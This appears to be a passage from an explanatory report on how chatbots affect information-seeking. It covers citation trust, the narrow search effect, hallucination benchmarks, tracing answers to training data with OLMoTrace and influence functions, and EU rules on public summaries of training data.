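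Chatbot users visited about six sites in a session when they used only a chatbot, and about 21 when they also used a search engine. Much of this difference reflects time spent online. When the researchers compared sessions by the same person and controlled for length, chatbot-only sessions no longer differed significantly from search-only ones, and mixed sessions covered about two more sites. Even that difference may come from the task, because planning a holiday takes more reading than checking a recipe and is more likely to involve both tools.

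The same problem affects the study's larger dataset, which covers 4,394 people who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. They visited more sites each week after they started, but some may have started because they had a new project to research. Chatbots have apparently not stopped people from browsing, but the number of sites they visit doesn't show whether those pages correct or broaden what the chatbot told them.

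Chatbots may also widen the range of things people ask. Yu and colleagues classified 79% of the ChatGPT messages they studied as unsuitable for a search engine. Many of these asked for fiction, images or editing, so the wider range does little to make up for narrower answers to factual questions. In long conversations, users' messages became 4.6% less varied by the 70th turn, as people followed up on what the chatbot had just written.

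### Trust in links that few people open

A link can make a claim more convincing even to readers who never open it. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how chatbots could signal reliability, regarded sources as proof of a claim, but many acknowledged that they might not take the time to inspect them. Making sources easier to see doesn't seem to be enough to get people to open them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) showed 394 people sources in one of four layouts, including a list that users had to expand and a sidebar beside the text. People moved the mouse over sources much more often when the layout made them prominent, but they seldom clicked on them with any layout.

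Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether the links have to be relevant. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those with citations, the researchers swapped in links from other participants' questions, so an answer about tax might cite a page about dogs. Their regression gives

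trust = *a* + 0.39*C* − 0.27*R* + *controls*

where *a* is a constant, *C* is 1 if the answer has any citation, and *R* is 1 if its citations are random. Relevant citations therefore raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a gain that small is weak evidence, especially because the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

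Participants checked the citations for 9.8% of the answers that had them, and checking only meant hovering over a number to reveal the web address. They had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others. Checking may have exposed poor sources, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted.

A larger experiment produced stronger evidence that bad citations raise trust as much as good ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. On average, references increased trust by the same amount whether the links were accurate or were broken, invalid or made up. The increase was statistically significant for only three individual subjects (inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI). It was not significant for gun control, vaccines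 or climate change, perhaps because people already had firm views on them.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether bad links reduce trust, possibly because readers can spot a random address at a glance but have to open an invented link to a plausible site to discover that it is wrong. Chatbots' citation errors are often of the second kind.

Li and Aral also tested colouring the text to show where the model was more or less certain. The colouring lowered trust even when some of it signalled high confidence. A company that wants users to trust its product therefore has a reason to add links but little reason to show the model's uncertainty. One benefit of references was that people who received them clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same answer without them.

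### The user's wording and the system's answer

People can also get narrow answers because they ask narrow questions. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) was among the first studies of whether conversational search encourages people to look for information that agrees with them. Li and Aral point out that early experiments of this kind assigned people to different systems that also gave them different information, so it is hard to tell whether the system or the information caused any change.

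Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, separated the two causes across 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They asked people what they believed about subjects such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then what they would type into Google. People's search terms tended to lean slightly towards their existing beliefs, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.34. In the study where people chose a food or drink to look up, only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they already thought.

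To measure the effect of wording, the researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for terms such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six subjects, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. When another group saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the results, not the words typed, had changed people's minds. ChatGPT's answers to opposite questions also moved beliefs apart, by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, crime and petrol prices, even though each answer mentioned the other side.

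Those assigned terms were more one-sided than most people's own. In a more natural test, 751 people gave their views on caffeine and then searched either in their own words or for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 among those who used the balanced term. The researchers attributed only about 0.045 of the 0.64 points to the direction of the search term. Wording therefore explains a small part of why people keep their beliefs, and most of that persistence would presumably remain however they phrased the search.

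Users did not easily correct the problem by searching again. Their final beliefs were just as closely tied to their original ones, though that study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to consider what the opposite search might have shown roughly halved the effect of the assigned search term.

An experiment with a custom chatbot built on ChatGPT shows the system's own effect most clearly. All 793 participants wrote their own questions about how age affects mental ability. The chatbot was instructed to give a randomly chosen half the most relevant and accurate answer, and the rest a balanced view with several perspectives. Both versions had a limit of about 250 words. People who received the broader answers ended with a more positive view of ageing and mental ability (3.98 against 3.40), and the two groups rated their answers as equally useful and relevant. Because the versions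 were assigned at random, differences in how people worded their questions can't explain the result.

One line in a system prompt can therefore change what people believe, regardless of what they ask. Leung and Urminsky did not test which version left people with more accurate beliefs, so the broader answer was not necessarily better.

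## Tracing an answer to its training data

When a chatbot answers without searching for sources, the user has no link to open. The model may have learned the answer from an encyclopedia, a forum post or a government script, or it may have made the answer up, and the wording doesn't show which. To find out, someone has to search the training corpus or estimate how the model would behave if part of the corpus had been left out of training.

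### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a set of hard factual questions to measure guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The model has no web search or documents, and is told to answer if it is confident and otherwise to decline. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

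The company's "hallucination rate" is

rate = *I* / (*I* + *P* + *N*)

where *I* is the number of incorrect answers, *P* the number of partly correct ones and *N* the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers are not in the denominator. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not to half of all the questions.

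Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, reports guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next models guessed more often, with November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

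The rate can mislead on its own, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. The same arithmetic gives these results per 100 questions:

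| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave 21 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about seven more wrong ones. Which model is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so a quiz player would probably prefer Fable, while a pharmacist might prefer Argon. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest (8%). The rate can also change with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium.

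These figures overstate how often people get wrong answers in ordinary use. The questions are meant for experts, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the current set of 3,000 leaves out questions that had become too easy. A chatbot with search turned on could also have looked up many of the answers.

OpenAI reported a far lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company's launch post first gave the rate as 4.2% and, by the end of the afternoon, as 2%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to make the numbers its best estimate. The 2% and Artificial Analysis' 50% don't necessarily conflict, because they are based on different questions and probably different denominators.

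### Searching the corpus with OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the full training corpora of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses this access to search a model's whole corpus for passages that match its answer word for word. The largest of the three models covered has a corpus of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The corpus includes the developer's post-training examples as well as web pages. When OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem, for instance, the tool found one line of the calculation in the post-training data.

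Comparing every phrase with 4.6 trillion tokens one at a time would take far too long, so the researchers built an index called a suffix array. It treats every position in the corpus as the start of a passage and lists the passages in sorted order, like a dictionary, so those that begin with the same words are next to each other. To look up a phrase, the software compares it with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain it and repeats with the other half. With 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps.

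For each word of the answer, the tool first finds the longest run of text that starts with that word and appears in the corpus. A run can't continue past a full stop, and the tool drops any run that lies inside a longer one.

It then filters out common phrases. An answer may contain "one of the most important", which matches a great many unrelated pages. For each run, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens:

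P(run) = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂) × … × *p*(*t*ₖ)

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of all tokens in the corpus that are token *t*. The product is small if the run is long or contains rare words. The tool keeps the runs with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, rounded up. The researchers had tried keeping the longest runs instead, but this led to less relevant documents.

For each remaining run, the tool retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It merges runs that overlap and combines excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents by the words they share with the user's question and the model's answer combined, using BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight. The user sees the matching runs highlighted in the answer, with the documents listed beside it.

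Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. Finding the runs and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on a single machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage. The retrieved documents were only moderately relevant. GPT-4o rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top-ranked document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. In an earlier round, GPT-4o's scores had agreed fairly well with a human expert's (a correlation of 0.73).

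### One sentence about Celine Dion

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the matching step with an answer about the singer Celine Dion. In a sentence about her victory in the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest, the software found two matching runs of text, "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne".

The first run ends at "1988" because no document in the corpus continues those exact words with "Eurovision". The model therefore did not copy the whole sentence from one document. The documents that contain the first run may not be about Dion. They could describe an athlete whose career took off when she won a tournament in 1988.

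The filter and the ranking deal with some of this. Suppose that "she" makes up one in 500 tokens, "won" one in 5,000 and "the" one in 20. Multiplying these frequencies gives one in 50 million for "she won the". If "Eurovision" makes up one token in a million, "Song" one in 10,000 and "Contest" one in 20,000, the product for "Eurovision Song Contest" is one in 200 trillion. Both phrases have three words, but the tool would choose the second because its words are rarer.

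If this sentence were the whole answer and about 30 tokens long, the tool would keep two runs. A page about Dion's Eurovision win would then rank well above one about an athlete, because the Dion page shares more words with the question and the answer. A user who clicked on the first run might still find only the page about the athlete.

### What a match leaves open

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as the cause of an answer, or as citations that support it. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in the corpus. But many other pages must give the same fact in different words, and the model could have learned it from any of them. If the developer removed every document containing the exact phrase and retrained the model, its answers would probably still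 include the fact.

A match doesn't show that the claim is true, either. A page may quote a false claim to refute it, and the highlighted text would look the same. But the tool lets a user read more of the document and, for most web pages, find the original address, so it is useful for checking a source if the user reads beyond the highlighted words.

The opposite error is just as likely, because the search misses paraphrased facts. If OLMo had written that Seattle put up the tower for its world's fair, the answer could have come from the same page without sharing a long run of words with it. The search would also miss translated facts. Waight and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that Chinese text can shift a model's answers in English, and an exact-match search would not detect that influence.

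Tests on computer code give some idea of how much small changes affect tracing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary experiments on code with renamed variables. A search method scored higher the closer the true source was to the top of its results. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that appeared in many other documents. OLMoTrace scored higher than the other method on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name.

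The tool can highlight only text that appears in the answer. If an answer about inflation mentions only monetary policy, the tool can look for the source of that explanation but can't show the user that supply shocks are missing. A researcher has to suspect the gap first, but can then use the same index to count how often any phrase appears in an open corpus. If supply shocks turned out to be common in the corpus, a shortage of text would not explain the omission, and post-training would be a more likely cause. This kind of check is probably the most useful thing an open corpus offers for studying narrow answers.

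### Influence functions

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's predictions would change if its developer retrained it without a particular training example, as *Under the Influence* (2026) explains. Retraining a model once for each of 3.2 billion documents is impossible, so the method works from the finished model. In its standard form, the estimate is

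Δ ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*ₐᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ₓ

Here Δ is the estimated rise in the model's error on an answer after removing document *x* from the training data, and *n* is the number of training documents. The gradients *g*ₐ and *g*ₓ are lists showing how a small change in each parameter affects the model's error on the answer and on the document, respectively. *H*, the Hessian, is a table showing how the effect of changing one parameter depends on the others.

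If Δ is positive, the document made the answer more likely. The calculation doesn't require the document and the answer to share any words, so it could in principle identify a paraphrase or a translation that OLMoTrace would miss.

*H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters would need a table of about 10²¹ numbers, more than anyone can store. Influence functions also need a gradient for every document under consideration. Liu and colleagues judged the method intractable for corpora of trillions of tokens and chose word matching partly for that reason. Since 2023, other researchers have developed approximations that work on large language models but are less accurate than the full calculation.

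Researchers are only now learning how much accuracy these approximations lose. In November 2026, *Under the Influence* presented the first systematic evaluation of influence functions for tracing what a language model learned in its main training. The documents the methods picked out were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property under study. For example, someone investigating why a model praises a president might get neutral articles about the president's country. The results also varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation.

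An estimate of this kind needs checking, and the only conclusive check is to retrain the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, did this using about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics processors, the equivalent of one processor running for nearly eight months. Checking a commercial chatbot this way would presumably take far more computing.

Different methods can also trace the same answer to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method suits their claim. This matters because researchers hope to use these methods to decide how much developers owe the owners of training text. In a payment dispute, the publisher and the developer would each have reason to choose the method that favors them. Requiring them to agree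 on several methods in advance would reduce the problem.

Better approximations can't solve the problem of repeated text. If 30 newspapers printed the same government script, removing one copy would change almost nothing, so each copy's influence would be close to zero even if the 30 together had changed the model's answers. An investigator would have to group the copies first and estimate the effect of removing them all.

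### Models with secret corpora

Outsiders can't use either method on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. OLMoTrace requires the training corpus, and influence functions require both the corpus and the model's parameters. Developers of open-weight models release the parameters but often not the corpus. Memorisation tests such as Waight and colleagues' can show that some text was in a secret corpus, but not which answers it affected. Developers are in a better position because, according to Liu and colleagues, OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data.

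Companies have also been disclosing less about that data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment led from Stanford University, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

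The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The 2025 edition added new criteria, including some on how companies acquire data, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company could therefore score lower without withdrawing any information. But there is separate evidence of a real decline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google released its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late.

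Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies tended to score poorly in 2023, 2024 and 2025 on training data matters such as copyright, licences and personal information.

### The EU's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The US purchasing rules let a company show information about its data to a federal agency without showing it to anyone else.

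The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Enforcement began a year later, with some older models exempt until 2027. REVERA's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models* puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to identify the public datasets they used, the names of their crawlers and the websites those crawlers visited. Companies must also describe any AI-generated training text and their measures against illegal content. They need to list only the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content collected, and small companies can list a smaller share. The Commission calls the template a "common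 minimal baseline".

A summary of training data leaves out the documents, so nobody can use it to trace an answer. A company that modifies someone else's model has to summarize only the data it added and refer readers to the original model's summary. If the original developer published a poor summary, or none, users of the modified model can't learn much about most of its training text.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has been collecting and grading the published summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted five days after enforcement began, the lab gave most of them about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The researchers had trouble finding some of the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the documentation for its models.

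Most companies disclosed that they used Common Crawl, but not which version. No provider named the specific websites it crawled. Some statements were noncommittal, such as one that Microsoft "may use" a measure to filter illegal content. Google covered a family of models in one document, even though the models differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often revealed differences between related models.

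By the time of AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later and longer list, the group had found 80 summaries and thought that another 46 were missing. In August it had found only one from a Chinese company, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent now have entries too. These are some of the grades, where A+ is the highest and F the lowest:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
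| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | C+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The grades reflect AIAL's own reading of the law, which a regulator or court might not share. The group believes most providers are trying to "box-tick" their way through the duty. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied. The high grades for Apertus and several smaller European models show that a developer can fill in the template well. However, a public project has less to lose from doing so than a company with many competitors and lawsuits.

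### Trade secrets and copyright

Developers have good reason to keep some of this information confidential. The choice of data, the filters and the proportion of each source affect how good a model is, and a rival could copy them without paying for the experiments behind them. This argument is much stronger for the filters and proportions than for the names of websites. Large developers already collect much of the same public text, so a rival would learn little from seeing Wikipedia or a national newspaper on a list.

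Copyright gives the owners of text a reason to want more disclosure and developers a reason to resist it. An author or publisher who doesn't know which sites a crawler visited can't easily object, negotiate a fee or sue. A website also can't block a crawler without knowing its name, and AIAL found that Mistral and some other developers had not named theirs. The group also points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' comments, while Anthropic's summary does not identify the sites it collected from. A company facing such claims may worry that a detailed list will become evidence against it, which is understandable but a weak reason to let it keep the list secret.

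The copyright argument is stronger against publishing a whole corpus. A developer doesn't own most of the text, and putting copies online could itself infringe copyright or expose personal information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even their search tool makes such material easier to find.

A developer could limit this risk by letting people search its corpus but returning only short excerpts and web addresses. OLMoTrace shows about 80 tokens around each match at first and up to 500 on request. An independent auditor could also examine the corpus in confidence instead, as with retrieval logs. Neither arrangement would require the developer to publish its filters or proportions.

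### Could a summary have revealed a skewed corpus?

Suppose a developer trained a model on CulturaX, the collection in which Waight and colleagues found text matching Chinese state media, and published a summary like most of those AIAL examined. Readers would learn that the training data included pages from Common Crawl, as do those of most large models, but they would have no reason to suspect a slant in the Chinese text.

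A complete list of websites would have helped only a little. It would probably have included large state outlets, but most of the matching documents were on other sites, whose names would not have shown that they carried such material. A summary also would not include the most important finding, that matches were more common among documents about China's leaders.

Lists of websites are better for detecting the other kind of skew, in which whole outlets leave the corpus. Independent outlets seem to have left the English corpus that Li, Haider and colleagues studied. If a developer published a proper list for each new model, a reader could compare the lists from two years and see which news organisations had disappeared.

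The most useful entry might be the version of each public dataset. Common Crawl's archives are dated, and anyone can download them. An outsider who knew which ones a developer had used could run Waight and colleagues' text matching on the same pages. The result would be approximate, because developers filter and reweight what they download. Showing that the text had changed the model's answers would still require an experiment such as retraining. But researchers would have a specific collection to examine, and companies could disclose the version without revealing their filters or the proportions of their data.
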